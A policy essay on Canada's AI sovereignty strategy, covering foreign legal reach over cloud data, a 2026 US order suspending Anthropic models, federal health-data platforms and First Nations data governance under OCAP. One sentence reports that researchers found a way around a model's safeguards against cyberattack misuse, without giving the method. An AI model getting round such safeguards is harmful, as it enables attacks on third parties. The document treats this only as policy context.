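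In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French data would never go to the American government without French approval. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before" (quoted in Brock University, 2026).

In *Microsoft says U.S. law takes precedence over Canadian data sovereignty*, Rudolph drew a conclusion about Canada from the French testimony. The inference is reasonable, since the same American law covers both countries, but Carniaux was speaking about French data and Microsoft did not make the statement in the headline.

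In December 2025, however, Microsoft (2025) announced a plan to protect Canada's digital sovereignty, along with $7.5 billion of investment in the country over two years. It said its contracts would commit it to challenging any government demand for Canadian government or commercial customers' data "where we have a legal basis for doing so". It also promised to pursue every legal and diplomatic avenue, including litigation, if it were ever ordered to suspend operations in Canada. The Moncton firm would be covered by the first promise but not the second, which applies to cloud services for government customers.

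Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was more confident in an interview with CTV. He said there "typically is" a legal basis for going to court over Canadian data, and that Microsoft could also rely on its relationships in Washington, according to CP24's *Microsoft will 'stand up to defend' Canadian digital sovereignty, president says* (2025).

Microsoft has promised to fight American demands for Canadian data, and its record suggests it will. It was still contesting the Irish warrant before the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law. But it hasn't promised to disobey an American court if it loses, and no American company could credibly promise that, so a better-worded contract won't remove the risk of disclosure.

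### What customer-held keys prevent

Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, can close part of this gap. If the cloud provider holds the key, a court can order it to unscramble the files. If the Moncton firm keeps the only key on its own premises, the provider can hand over only scrambled files. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits it would have to let Trump spy on EU data* lists only two exceptions to American reach, private keys and providers outside American jurisdiction.

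Encryption protects data better when the provider never has the key, but cloud companies often let customers "manage" a key that stays in the provider's own key store. Microsoft said in December 2025 that Canadian customers would be able to keep keys on their own premises or with a trusted third party.

This works well for storage but less well for AI. A GPU can't train a model on scrambled X-rays, so the firm has to give the rented machine the key, which makes the images readable there during training. Confidential computing reduces this risk by unscrambling data only inside a protected part of the chip that the provider's staff can't see into. Microsoft promised to bring its latest version to Canada in 2026. The firm would then depend less on the cloud company's honesty and more on the security of the chip, which an American company probably designed.

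Even perfect encryption leaves account names, billing records and log-in times visible to the provider. It also doesn't keep the service running. If the provider closes the account, the firm can't reach its files, even though it still holds the encryption key. To keep working, it needs a copy of its X-rays and its model elsewhere, and software that will run on another company's machines.

### The agreement Canada has not signed

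Canada and the United States have been negotiating a CLOUD Act agreement since March 2022. They had not reached one when Lawfare, a US national-security law publication, discussed the talks in 2026, and there has been no sign of one since.

American police who want data from a purely Canadian company must now ask the Canadian government for help under a treaty, and Canadian police make the same kind of request in the other direction. Both sides find this process slow. An agreement would let each country's police send orders directly to the other country's providers.

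Lawfare considers an agreement essential for fighting serious crime. Microsoft also supports one, arguing that it would bring safeguards and that neither country could use it to target the other's people. An agreement would also spare Microsoft from choosing between two countries' laws. And it could make Canada a qualifying government, which would let providers bring the stronger court challenge.

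In *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025), the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab urges Canada to reject the agreement, partly because the United States does not recognise human rights obligations outside its borders. Balsillie Papers calls for the talks to be suspended, arguing that American authorities could obtain Canadian data under standards that would be unconstitutional in Canada. It cites Britain's use of its own agreement to make more than 20,000 direct requests to American providers in two years, overwhelmingly to intercept communications. That figure is good evidence that police will use a direct channel heavily once they have it, but it covers only British requests to American companies, so it doesn't show how often American police would use the channel in Canada.

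Refusing to sign the agreement would not protect data that American companies hold, because the US can already demand it under the CLOUD Act without Canada's consent. Signing would mainly remove the protection that customers of Canadian companies have now, which would weaken the best argument for choosing the third quote.

The dispute has spread to Bill C-22, a Canadian surveillance bill. Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026) warns that the bill would bring an agreement closer. Lawfare warns that its powers to make providers build in access for police could put an agreement out of reach. Policy Options reports concern that the bill could give American police access to data in Canada even if a Canadian company holds it. If so, the bill would weaken the protection that Ottawa is paying for through its AI strategy.

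### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, eight days after Carney launched the strategy, the US government cited national security in ordering the American AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Canadians. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

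Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and objected to the order, but complied.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some American organisations had already regained Mythos 5, a less restricted model for trusted partners, after the government approved their access on 26 June. At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners.

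None of the protections against the CLOUD Act would have helped. The government used export controls and didn't ask for anybody's data, so there was no warrant to contest and encryption keys were irrelevant. The controls took effect at once. A promise to go to court, like the one Microsoft has made, might have shortened the interruption, but it's hard to see how such a promise could have prevented it. The location of the machines didn't matter either, since customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds also lost access.

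Canadian data centres would not have helped either, because they can't run a model whose owner won't release it. A customer needed another model to switch to. The strategy had already warned that dependence on foreign models gives others "points of leverage", and it promises to support Canadian and open-source models. A model that a Canadian company has already downloaded onto its own machines would be very hard to take away.

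Carney drew a similar lesson in Ireland two days later. "It is never a good idea to have one option", he said, adding that nobody had done anything wrong (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). In Europe, the order confirmed fears of an American "kill switch", according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

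Since June, foreign withdrawal of AI has no longer been a hypothetical risk, though the episode was limited. Washington did not single out Canada, and the two Anthropic models it withdrew had been on the market for only three days. Most users could fall back on older models, and the computers that run Canadian hospitals were not withdrawn. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

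### Cohere and the argument over what to control

Cohere is Canada's main alternative to companies like Anthropic, and federal support for it has become a test of what the government means by sovereignty. The government offered Cohere up to $240 million, making it the first recipient of the AI Compute Challenge. But an American company, CoreWeave, built and operates the computing infrastructure.

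BetaKit's *What Canada's AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* is an opinion piece from before the June strategy. It uses this deal to argue that Canada has been rewarding projects as sovereign for bringing machines, jobs and investment to the country, without asking who holds the encryption keys or which country's law governs the operator. According to the piece, start-ups respond sensibly by building quickly on American platforms, then find Canadian control expensive to add when a hospital or government department asks for it years later. It argues that Canada should settle who has control before paying for more capacity.

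Canadian cloud companies would gain the most from such a rule. ThinkOn, a Canadian provider, makes a similar complaint about foreign-owned clouds and sells the alternative. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the point about incentives is strong, because companies will supply Canadian locations if that is what Ottawa pays for.

The Cohere deal looks better when the models are considered separately from the computers they are trained on. An American order to CoreWeave could halt Cohere's work or expose data on those computers. But Cohere owns the models it trains there, and if it keeps copies elsewhere, it could run them on other computers. Its June 2026 deal with Bell, Hypertec and Buzz HPC suggests it could do so. The federal money may therefore help protect Canada against a loss of access to foreign models, even though it leaves Cohere dependent on an American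 operator. Requiring Cohere to store its models with a Canadian provider and have another place to run them would have removed much of the objection to the deal at little cost.

At the Nrth festival in September 2026, John Weigelt of Microsoft and Michael Pelosi of Cohere argued that Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control rather than try to build everything at home (Potter, 2026, *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question*).

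Both speakers' employers, Microsoft and Cohere, benefit from this position. Microsoft would lose business if Canada required Canadian ownership throughout. Cohere depends on an American operator for its federally funded computing and sells its models through Microsoft's cloud. Still, their position is close to the government's build-partner-buy rule, and The Logic reported that the Treasury Board called total digital autonomy impossible in a white paper.

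The BetaKit piece and ITIF both accept foreign participation, but they disagree about the default. A selective approach requires someone to list what Canada must control, and until that list exists, it leaves everything with the cheapest provider. ITIF offers a list that reserves the strictest controls for defence, intelligence and classified systems. That list seems too short, because it leaves out patient records, which aren't classified but which a hospital can't wait 18 days to get back.

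A better list would treat the two dangers separately. A tax agency needs protection from both foreign courts and a cut-off. A public weather service holds little confidential data but has to keep running, so it could use an American cloud as long as it had a tested backup. Protecting a university's experimental chatbot from either danger may not be worth a higher price. Sorting services this way would let Canada reserve its limited domestic capacity for the ones that need it.

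### The government's own cloud

Ottawa is a large customer and can set its own terms. For years, under its "cloud first" policy, it told departments to consider public clouds before any other option, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Government of Canada White Paper*. The federal government spent almost $1.3 billion on American cloud services between 2021 and late 2025, mostly with Microsoft, according to The Canadian Press' *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts*.

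In September 2025 Carney announced plans for a "Canadian sovereign cloud". Shared Services Canada's *Request for Information* sets out the conditions for the government's own purchases, which are much stricter than anything in the AI strategy. Data must stay in Canada at all times. Neither the provider nor its ultimate parent company may be subject to foreign laws that could force it to disclose data or interrupt service without Canada's consent. These conditions would exclude every American hyperscaler.

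They might also exclude many Canadian companies. If Microsoft is right about minimum contacts, a Canadian provider could be disqualified for having a handful of American customers. The competition, which has the strictest sovereignty rule in the federal government, is also open only to small and medium-sized businesses, the part of the market with the least capacity. Statistics Canada defines these as businesses with fewer than 500 employees. This excludes Bell and TELUS, which are planning the biggest Canadian data centres, unless Ottawa invites them to a separate, targeted competition, which it has reserved the right to hold.

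Shared Services Canada planned to open the main competition by the end of September 2026. There is no public sign of a contract as of early December, though the department has said it may keep some of the targeted competitions secret for security reasons. It also says the sovereign cloud will add to existing cloud contracts, not replace them.

On a smaller scale, ThinkOn already runs the infrastructure behind CANChat, the government's AI assistant. The company says the platform serves thousands of employees in 23 departments (ThinkOn, 2026). An assistant for office work is a sensible place to start because a failure would be annoying but not dangerous.

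Elsewhere in government, National Defence has doubled its new contracts with American technology giants, signing deals worth $67.7 million with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and their Canadian subsidiaries (Cosh, 2026, *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts With U.S. Tech Giants*). The total doesn't show how sensitive the work is, and some of it may have no Canadian substitute, but defence is the one area where even ITIF wants the strictest controls.

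Officials also need to agree on which companies are Canadian. Collins (2026) reported in *Disguise Canadian?* that the government described three companies working on a procurement chatbot as based in Ottawa, although all three have their headquarters abroad. The Canadian Shield Institute has since urged the government to tighten its definition, according to Kervin (2026) in *Who gets to count as 'Canadian' in tech procurement?*.

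Under its November rules, the Compute Access Fund pays more towards services from Canadian-owned and Canadian-controlled providers. In *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, McIntyre (2026) considers these rules the government's clearest definition so far. The cloud notice is clearer on jurisdiction, so a company could easily qualify for the fund but still fail the test for the government's cloud.

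### Partnering with Germany

The Sovereign Technology Alliance could reduce dependence on the United States without everything having to be built in Canada. ISED wants the members to share models and infrastructure, do joint research, and open government contracts to each other's companies. A Canadian department could then run a German model, for example, or use a German data centre if a Canadian one failed. Canada plans to bring more countries into the alliance.

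Read literally, this conflicts with the strategy's test. Germany's government is also foreign, and a German provider must obey German courts and European law. Microsoft points out that the European Union and Canada also have rules allowing authorities to demand data from outside their borders. Moving data that must stay under Canadian law from an American cloud to a German one would still leave it subject to foreign law.

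The alliance makes more sense as protection against a supplier cutting Canada off. Suppose an American supplier and a German supplier each had a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. If the two risks were unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.25%. But the risks are related, because a German data centre probably uses American chips too. Canada would also have to keep its software ready to run on either system, which would cost money even in years when neither supplier withdrew.

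So far the alliance is mostly a statement of intent. The strategy does not identify a shared model or data centre, or commit members to keep serving each other in a crisis. A binding commitment to maintain service would do more for Canada than further joint research, because the strategy's test is meant to rule out services that a foreign government can cut off at its discretion.

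## Data as a national asset

Even with Canadian data centres and software, developers need data to train models, and the government believes Canada has an enormous supply. Under "Unlocking the power of data" in Pillar 4, ISED writes that federal, provincial and territorial institutions have built up deep records over decades of delivering services, funding research and regulating industries. Most of these records sit in separate systems that don't share data with each other, so companies that could use them to build products can't access them. ISED concludes that Canada must treat data as "a strategic national asset".

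Data has an advantage over most assets, such as oil, because it can be reused. The hospitals that gave the Moncton firm 200,000 X-rays can give the same X-rays to a university. Sharing them would cost fairly little, so leaving them on a server that nobody uses is a waste.

Data also differs from oil in ways that make sharing riskier. A hospital can't take an X-ray back once somebody has copied it. Several parties also already have a claim to the X-ray. In *McInerney v. MacDonald*, a 1992 case from New Brunswick, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a doctor owns the physical record, but the patient keeps an interest in the information and generally has a right to see it. Calling the record a national asset gives the country a claim too. ISED wants the data "responsibly stewarded", but doesn't explain whose claim takes priority if a patient, a hospital, a province and Ottawa disagree.

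### What ISED proposes

The plan depends on common standards. One hospital may record a broken wrist as a numeric code, another as "distal radius fx" in a typed note, and a third in French. Software can't count these as the same injury until someone converts the records to a shared format. ISED also wants secure platforms with strong privacy protections, where users can work with records from many places at once.

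Health comes first because everybody relies on the health system, and a universal public system produces a huge number of records. ISED expects shorter waits, more personalised medicine, fairer access to care and new business for Canadian companies. Other sectors will follow, but ISED sets no order or dates. It mentions energy, transportation, agriculture and natural resources as sectors where Canada has valuable data.

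The strategy commits $100 million to each of two health data projects, the Health Sector Data Space and a hospital platform called VITAL. A separate $200 million programme will pay for AI projects that expand access to primary care, cut emergency-room waits and reduce paperwork, according to Torys (2026).

### The Health Sector Data Space

ISED will launch the Data Space with the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI), an independent non-profit that gathers health statistics from across the country. CIHI already holds summaries of hospital stays, including diagnosis and length of stay. The Data Space is supposed to link "secure, private and standardized datasets" for clinical trials, health services research and measuring the health system's performance.

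That is nearly everything the strategy says about it. ISED doesn't list the datasets or say whether CIHI will hold them all. As of early December 2026, no obvious public document sets out who may apply, what companies may do with the data, or whether a province or patient can refuse. CIHI has long experience with sensitive records, so it may well have sensible rules in mind, but outsiders can't yet judge them.

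### VITAL

Fahad Razak and Amol Verma, two doctors at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, founded VITAL. Its first phase connects 160 hospitals in Ontario, Alberta and Quebec that serve more than 20 million people, according to a June announcement by the Government of Canada (2026). The records include doctors' notes, medical images and prescriptions, Verma told the University of Toronto's Temerty Faculty of Medicine. VITAL removes names and other identifying details before researchers use the records.

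The platform builds on GEMINI, a network that Razak and Verma also lead. GEMINI began in 2014 and now collects data from more than 40 Ontario hospitals, which care for over 60% of the province's hospital patients. It has contributed to more than 190 studies, according to Unity Health Toronto's *$100-million awarded to health data platform founded by St. Michael's Hospital physicians* (2026). Unity Health, which runs St. Michael's, puts VITAL's total funding at more than $210 million, including the new $100 million. Some of the earlier money came from the federal compute strategy, and some is paying to add rural hospitals and medical images.

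ISED plans to add five more provinces. A news summary by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) gives the number as eight, starting with Quebec and Alberta, but that figure probably includes Ontario and the other two current members. Unity Health says six more provinces and the Northwest Territories have expressed interest, which leaves Saskatchewan as the only province not on its list. None of the six appears to have formally joined by early December.

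New Brunswick is one of the six, so the Moncton firm might one day use VITAL. The platform is "federated": each province keeps its own records, and the analysis runs where the records are held. In a common form of federated training, the firm would send one copy of its model to computers in Ontario and another to computers in New Brunswick. Those computers would train each copy on the local X-rays and send back the model's adjusted numbers, but no images.

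Suppose one of those numbers starts at 0.50. Ontario, with 300,000 X-rays, adjusts it to 0.54, while New Brunswick, with 100,000, adjusts it to 0.46. Ontario has three times as many images, so its result counts three times as much, and the combined number is 0.52. The computers repeat this for every number in the model, send out the new version and start again. The firm ends up with a model trained on 400,000 X-rays, none of which left their home province.

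This solves the problem of location, but it doesn't settle whether the data is sovereign in the other three senses. Solomon calls VITAL part of a "sovereign health data ecosystem, governed in Canada". According to the federal announcement, each province will keep ownership and oversight of its hospital data, but the announcement doesn't rule out storing that data with an American cloud provider.

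The rules for users are also vague. The University of Toronto's *Vital near real-time health data for Trials, Artificial Intelligence* describes access for "authorized research and innovation". Companies are clearly among the intended users, since Unity Health wants private-sector partnerships and a speaker at the platform's launch looked forward to privately sponsored clinical trials, according to Unity Health Toronto (2026). But VITAL does not appear to have published its criteria for approving a company, or its terms on price and ownership of the resulting model.

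| Question | Health Sector Data Space | VITAL |
|---|---|---|
| What data does it link? | "Standardized datasets", not yet listed | Hospital records without names, including notes, images and prescriptions |
| Who holds the data? | Unclear; CIHI is the federal partner | Each province or territory |
| Who may apply to use it? | Unclear | "Authorized" researchers and innovators; criteria unclear |
| What may firms do with it? | Unclear, though trials are one purpose | Develop and test AI, and sponsor trials; commercial terms unclear |
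| Who can refuse? | Unclear | Provinces can stay out; the position of patients is unclear |

The commercial terms matter for sovereignty. ISED says nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters outside the country. If an American company bought the Moncton firm, it would own a model trained on Canadian patients' X-rays, even if the X-rays never left Canada. VITAL could require firms to keep such models available to Canadian hospitals at a fair price, but it would need to put that in the contract before training began.

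Patients may have little chance to refuse. Ontario's health privacy law, for example, lets hospitals release records for research without patients' consent if a research ethics board approves the plan and the hospital and researcher meet certain conditions. It also lets hospitals send records to CIHI for managing and planning the health system. There are good reasons for this, since asking millions of former patients for permission would be slow, and the results would be misleading if the sickest patients replied least often. A right to opt out would be a reasonable compromise, but VITAL does not appear to have announced one.

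### The evidence for sharing

Linking hospitals is attractive mainly because it gives researchers more cases to study. If a typical hospital sees an unusual kind of wrist fracture three times a year, a researcher there would need more than thirty years to collect 100 cases. A network of 160 such hospitals would see 480 a year. It would also have images from many different X-ray machines, which helps a firm test whether its model works outside the hospitals where it was trained.

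Clinical trials have a similar problem. Unity Health says that fewer than 5% of cancer patients enrol in one, although surveys suggest that 70% would like to. It also says that most Canadian hospitals lack the systems to recruit patients and run trials. VITAL could search current records for people who qualify, which a linked database should do well, but patients in remote towns may still have to travel for treatment.

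ISED's most striking evidence comes from CHARTWatch, a system that monitors measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate in patients at St. Michael's and warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned it on, according to the strategy. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Verma and colleagues in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*.

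Researchers compared patients on the general internal medicine ward before and after CHARTWatch began running in late 2020. The death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, or about five fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, the relative reduction was 26%. This is an impressive result if CHARTWatch caused it.

The study can't fully establish that CHARTWatch reduced deaths. It didn't assign patients to CHARTWatch at random, and the period after launch overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital also introduced new routines for responding to the warnings, which may have helped on their own. On wards without CHARTWatch, deaths fell only from 2.1% to 1.9%, which makes a general improvement across the hospital a less likely explanation. But the results are compatible with anything from no reduction to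 one of about 45%.

CHARTWatch is also weaker evidence for a national platform than for AI in hospitals. It was trained on data from St. Michael's own patients and tested there, so the hospital got these results without linking its records to anyone else's. A platform like VITAL would help test whether the system also saves lives in Calgary or Halifax.

### The privacy risk

Removing names does not make a record anonymous, as University of British Columbia researchers Dean Regier and Bret Nestor point out in Canada Healthwatch's *Health data sharing across provinces is the cornerstone of the government's new AI strategy* (2026). They note that more than 25 years ago, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that city, sex and date of birth were enough to identify about half of people.

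A rough calculation shows why. Moncton has about 80,000 residents, and there are around 58,000 combinations of sex and date of birth for people up to the age of 80. If each combination were equally likely, about a quarter of residents would be the only person in the city with theirs. In a community of 1,000 people, about 98% would have a unique combination.

VITAL can reduce the risk by giving researchers an age instead of a date of birth, though a rare disease or the date of an accident can also identify someone. The risk also grows over time. Regier and Nestor point to a breach that exposed the names and addresses, but no health records, of nearly three million Alberta voters. Each leak like this gives people more information to match against records that once looked anonymous. Federated training avoids moving the records, but the trained model may still reveal some of them.

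Neither researcher opposes sharing, and their own work with cancer patients across Canada found strong support for it, provided there were protections against re-identification and unintended uses. Their request seems modest for VITAL, a $210 million platform. They want provinces to insist on independent tests before joining, in which experts try to extract patients' information, and on repeat tests as methods of attack improve.

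### Health first, governance later

ISED writes that other sectors will follow health as "implementation develops and data governance matures". A generous reading is that ISED is promising caution, and Canada will learn from health before it opens up data on energy or farming. But the wording also implies that data governance is not yet mature, and Canada is starting with health, which has some of the most sensitive records.

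Health data is already more regulated than most data. Provinces have health privacy laws, ethics boards review research, and GEMINI has operated for twelve years. Health is a sensible place for Canada to start because its regulators are experienced. However, Regier and Nestor argue that Canada has never built the institutions or standards needed for AI-enabled sharing. An ethics board that is good at reviewing a heart attack study may have no way to check whether a company's model leaks patient records, or what the company will sell in five years.

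ISED could have reversed the order with little difficulty. VITAL expects to spend the next five years completing its infrastructure and setting up a central platform for researchers. Publishing the access rules in the first year would give patients and provinces time to object before companies came to depend on the data.

### The privacy bill

The strategy also promises to modernise consumer privacy law. Solomon tabled Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026, eleven days after the strategy's launch. The bill would replace the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal law for the private sector, with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill as continuing the implementation of "AI for All".

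The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). Companies could also face much larger fines. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, reports penalties of $10 million or up to 3% of global revenue, while Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives a maximum of $25 million or 5%. The two figures probably apply to different kinds of violation, as they did in the government's previous attempt at a privacy bill.

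This is the third attempt since 2020. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the first bill died when Parliament dissolved in 2021, and the second when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. The new bill would also move private-sector enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner to a new regulator that would oversee online safety as well. Some experts like this combination and others worry about it, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*.

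Over the summer, C-36 was at second reading in the House of Commons, but members had not begun to debate it (Parliament of Canada, *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session*, 2026). In late October, law professor Michael Geist still counted privacy reform among the digital bills before Parliament (*The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, 2026). There is no sign that it had passed by early December. According to Parliament Audit, Geist estimates that the law won't take effect until about 2030, even if it passes soon. By then, VITAL should be nearly complete.

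The delay matters less for health data than it seems. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains that the bill, like PIPEDA, would cover personal information that organisations collect, use or disclose in commercial activities. It could apply to the Moncton firm, but provincial law governs most of what a public hospital does with its records. The Privacy Act, which dates from 1983, governs the federal government's own records, and ISED promises only to "continue its review" of that law. The government has therefore proposed stricter rules for companies' data, while the strategy's argument about a national asset is largely about data that governments hold.

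### What the strategy says about Indigenous peoples

ISED's passage on data does not mention First Nations, Inuit or Métis. It lists federal, provincial and territorial institutions as holders of public data, although many First Nations governments run health centres and schools and keep their own records. Elsewhere in Pillar 4, ISED mentions First Nations once, when it praises Okaki, a company that supplies electronic medical records for all First Nations in Alberta.

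In a short passage of Pillar 2 on "Indigenous leadership in AI", ISED acknowledges that AI harms Indigenous peoples disproportionately. It says Canada "will" work with Indigenous communities to support self-determination "in Indigenous contexts" and to make sure that AI tools protect their cultures and languages. It is less definite about data, saying that Canada "can" develop shared AI training standards for Indigenous data by supporting Indigenous leaders and researchers around the world.

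Such standards might require a community's permission before anyone trains a model on recordings of its Elders, or they might only specify how to label the files. ISED doesn't say which it has in mind, who would write the standards, or whether companies would have to follow them. It also doesn't mention OCAP, First Nations' existing principles for governing their data.

The passage's one "key action" is to support Indigenous-led AI projects on culture and language. These would build on existing programmes at Canadian Heritage, the National Research Council and Mila, an AI institute in Montréal. The work is valuable, particularly for languages with few remaining speakers, but the action has no budget or deadline and does not cover health records.

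The phrase "Indigenous contexts" could also exclude a lot of data about Indigenous people. It plainly covers a Mi'kmaw school's language app. But if a patient from Elsipogtog, a Mi'kmaw community north of Moncton, has a broken wrist X-rayed at a city hospital, an official could easily treat the image as ordinary provincial data because the hospital serves everybody. The patient's community might disagree, especially if researchers wanted to compare injuries in Elsipogtog with those elsewhere.

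VITAL has gone further than the strategy on this. Unity Health Toronto describes a platform that will connect records from Indigenous primary care organisations to VITAL's hospital data. Indigenous organisations would govern the platform and the linked data, which they could use to see how often their patients go to hospital and how good the care is. The Indigenous Primary Health Care Council and Seventh Generation Midwives Toronto are partners, and researchers at Well Living House, a research centre under the Métis physician Janet Smylie, co-lead the work. Caroline Lidstone-Jones, the council's chief executive, expects the platform to advance Indigenous data sovereignty.

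If this works as described, it transfers real authority, but how far that authority extends is uncertain. Both partner organisations are in Ontario. The Government of Canada says that VITAL as a whole "incorporates Indigenous-led governance", but doesn't explain how this will work in other provinces or whether it covers hospital records outside the Indigenous platform. If New Brunswick joins, the province will own and oversee its hospital data, including the X-ray of the patient from Elsipogtog. The announcements so far don't show whether the community could refuse to let a company train AI on that X-ray.

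## How First Nations govern data

Canadian privacy law does not make clear whether Elsipogtog could refuse, because it protects the patient in the X-ray but not the patient's community. The OCAP principles protect both, and they apply to information about a First Nation even after people's names have been removed. All First Nations own the principles collectively, according to a fact sheet by the First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC, 2022), a national non-profit that has looked after OCAP since 2010.

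### What First Nations objected to

"We've been researched to death" is a common refrain in First Nations communities, and FNIGC's *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014) lists more than twenty complaints behind it. Researchers asked communities to approve studies that were already designed and often already funded. Governments collected far more data than their programmes needed, and led people to believe they would lose services if they refused to answer. Communities often never saw the results, and published research tended to portray them as poor, sick and violent.

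In 2002 Canada's Auditor General estimated that four federal organisations together required about 168 reports a year from each First Nation, or more than three a week. Officials didn't use many of these reports. According to FNIGC's *Exploration of the Impact of Canada's Information Management Regime* (2022), auditors criticised this excessive collection again in 2006, 2011 and 2018.

Yet First Nations often lacked basic facts about their own health. Three major national surveys that the federal government launched in 1994 left out people living on reserves, the land that the Crown sets aside for First Nations. Governments were therefore collecting too much data for their own purposes without gathering enough of what First Nations needed.

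### The Nuu-chah-nulth blood samples

The Nuu-chah-nulth are a group of First Nations on the west coast of Vancouver Island. In the early 1980s a local specialist estimated that two-thirds of them had arthritis or a related disease. Richard Ward, a geneticist at the University of British Columbia, got $330,000 from Health Canada to find out whether the cause was hereditary. He wrote to the chief and council of Ahousaht, one of the communities, that a proper study would identify everybody who needed help.

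Ward's team assessed 1,878 adults and took blood from 883 people between 1982 and 1985. Participants signed a consent form specific to rheumatic disease that allowed tests for genetic markers linked to it. Ward didn't find a genetic cause, and he reported this to his funder and in a medical journal, but not to the people who had given the blood.

In 1986 he moved to the University of Utah and took the samples with him. With a $172,000 grant from the US government, he used them to study the ancestry of the Nuu-chah-nulth, and concluded that they had been a distinct genetic group for 40,000 to 70,000 years. He later took a post at Oxford, where he kept the blood in a freezer and other researchers occasionally used it. Many participants learned of this only around 2000, when the Nuu-chah-nulth newspaper *Ha-Shilth-Sa* investigated (*Genetic researcher uses Nuu-chah-nulth blood for unapproved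 studies in Genetic Anthropology*).

Ward defended himself in Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Ward Responds*, saying that research standards had changed since 1982 and that a new way of studying DNA might have settled the arthritis question. That is a fair reason to keep the samples, but it hardly explains the ancestry research. Wiwchar (2004) also reports that while Ward was still drawing blood in Ahousaht, he told a BBC crew he was tracing the evolutionary history of First Nations, which, if true, means he had the ancestry research in mind before he finished collecting samples.

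The blood came back to the west coast in 2004, the same year the Nuu-chah-nulth formed a research ethics committee. Researchers must now meet the committee's standards before working in the territory. By Nuu-chah-nulth custom, people should not leave this world without all their parts. Larry Baird, who had given blood and campaigned for its return, eventually took what was left to a hospital to be destroyed, as Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Blood taken for research destroyed* describes.

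Part of what Ward did violated ordinary research ethics, because people had agreed to one use of their blood and he used it for another. *DNA on loan* (Arbour and Cook, 2006) proposes that researchers treat DNA as borrowed for the purpose the donor agreed to. But the ancestry findings also described Nuu-chah-nulth people who had never given blood, and no individual consent form could have covered them. The samples were also in a freezer in Oxford, so the Nuu-chah-nulth did not have physical control of them, whatever the form said.

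### How OCAP began

OCAP came out of the surveys that excluded reserves, not the Nuu-chah-nulth story, which broke too late. In 1996 a committee of chiefs called for First Nations to run their own health survey every four years. A pilot followed in 1997, and Inuit also took part.

The survey's steering committee then had to decide who would own the answers. At a brainstorming session in 1998, Cathryn George, who represented the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians, suggested "OCA", for ownership, control and access. The name referred to the Oka Crisis of 1990, an armed standoff over Mohawk land in Quebec. According to FNIGC's *Our History*, the committee soon added a "P" for possession because it mattered that First Nations possess their own data.

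The survey put the idea into practice by giving First Nations ownership of the data and the government a limited licence to use it. Anyone who wanted national figures needed approval from the national governing body, and anyone who wanted regional figures needed approval from a regional First Nations organisation. Nobody could see an individual community's data without that First Nation's direct consent. Reviewers from Harvard found the 2002–03 survey technically rigorous, which is decent evidence that research under First Nations control can be good.

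The steering committee became FNIGC in 2010, under a mandate from the Assembly of First Nations (AFN), the national organisation of First Nations chiefs. FNIGC had nearly 60 staff in 2024–25, and its board has representatives from ten regions and the AFN, according to FNIGC's *Coming Together*. It runs surveys, gives researchers access to data and teaches OCAP. More than 10,000 people have completed its online course since July 2023 (Lafrance, 2026, *FNIGC's The Fundamentals of OCAP® Online Course Marks a Major Milestone*). FNIGC describes itself as a technical body that doesn't speak for First Nations, so its approval of a project cannot replace a First Nation's own approval.

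### The four principles

Suppose a university wants to find out whether people in Elsipogtog break their wrists more often than people in Moncton.

Under the principle of ownership, Elsipogtog owns the information about its people as a group, much as each patient owns their personal information. The university would therefore sign a contract with the First Nation, through its chief and council, rather than with a nurse at the health centre. The contract would recognise Elsipogtog as the owner and give the university permission to use the data. Elsipogtog doesn't have to store the data to own it. It can appoint a steward, an organisation that looks after the data and answers to the First Nation.

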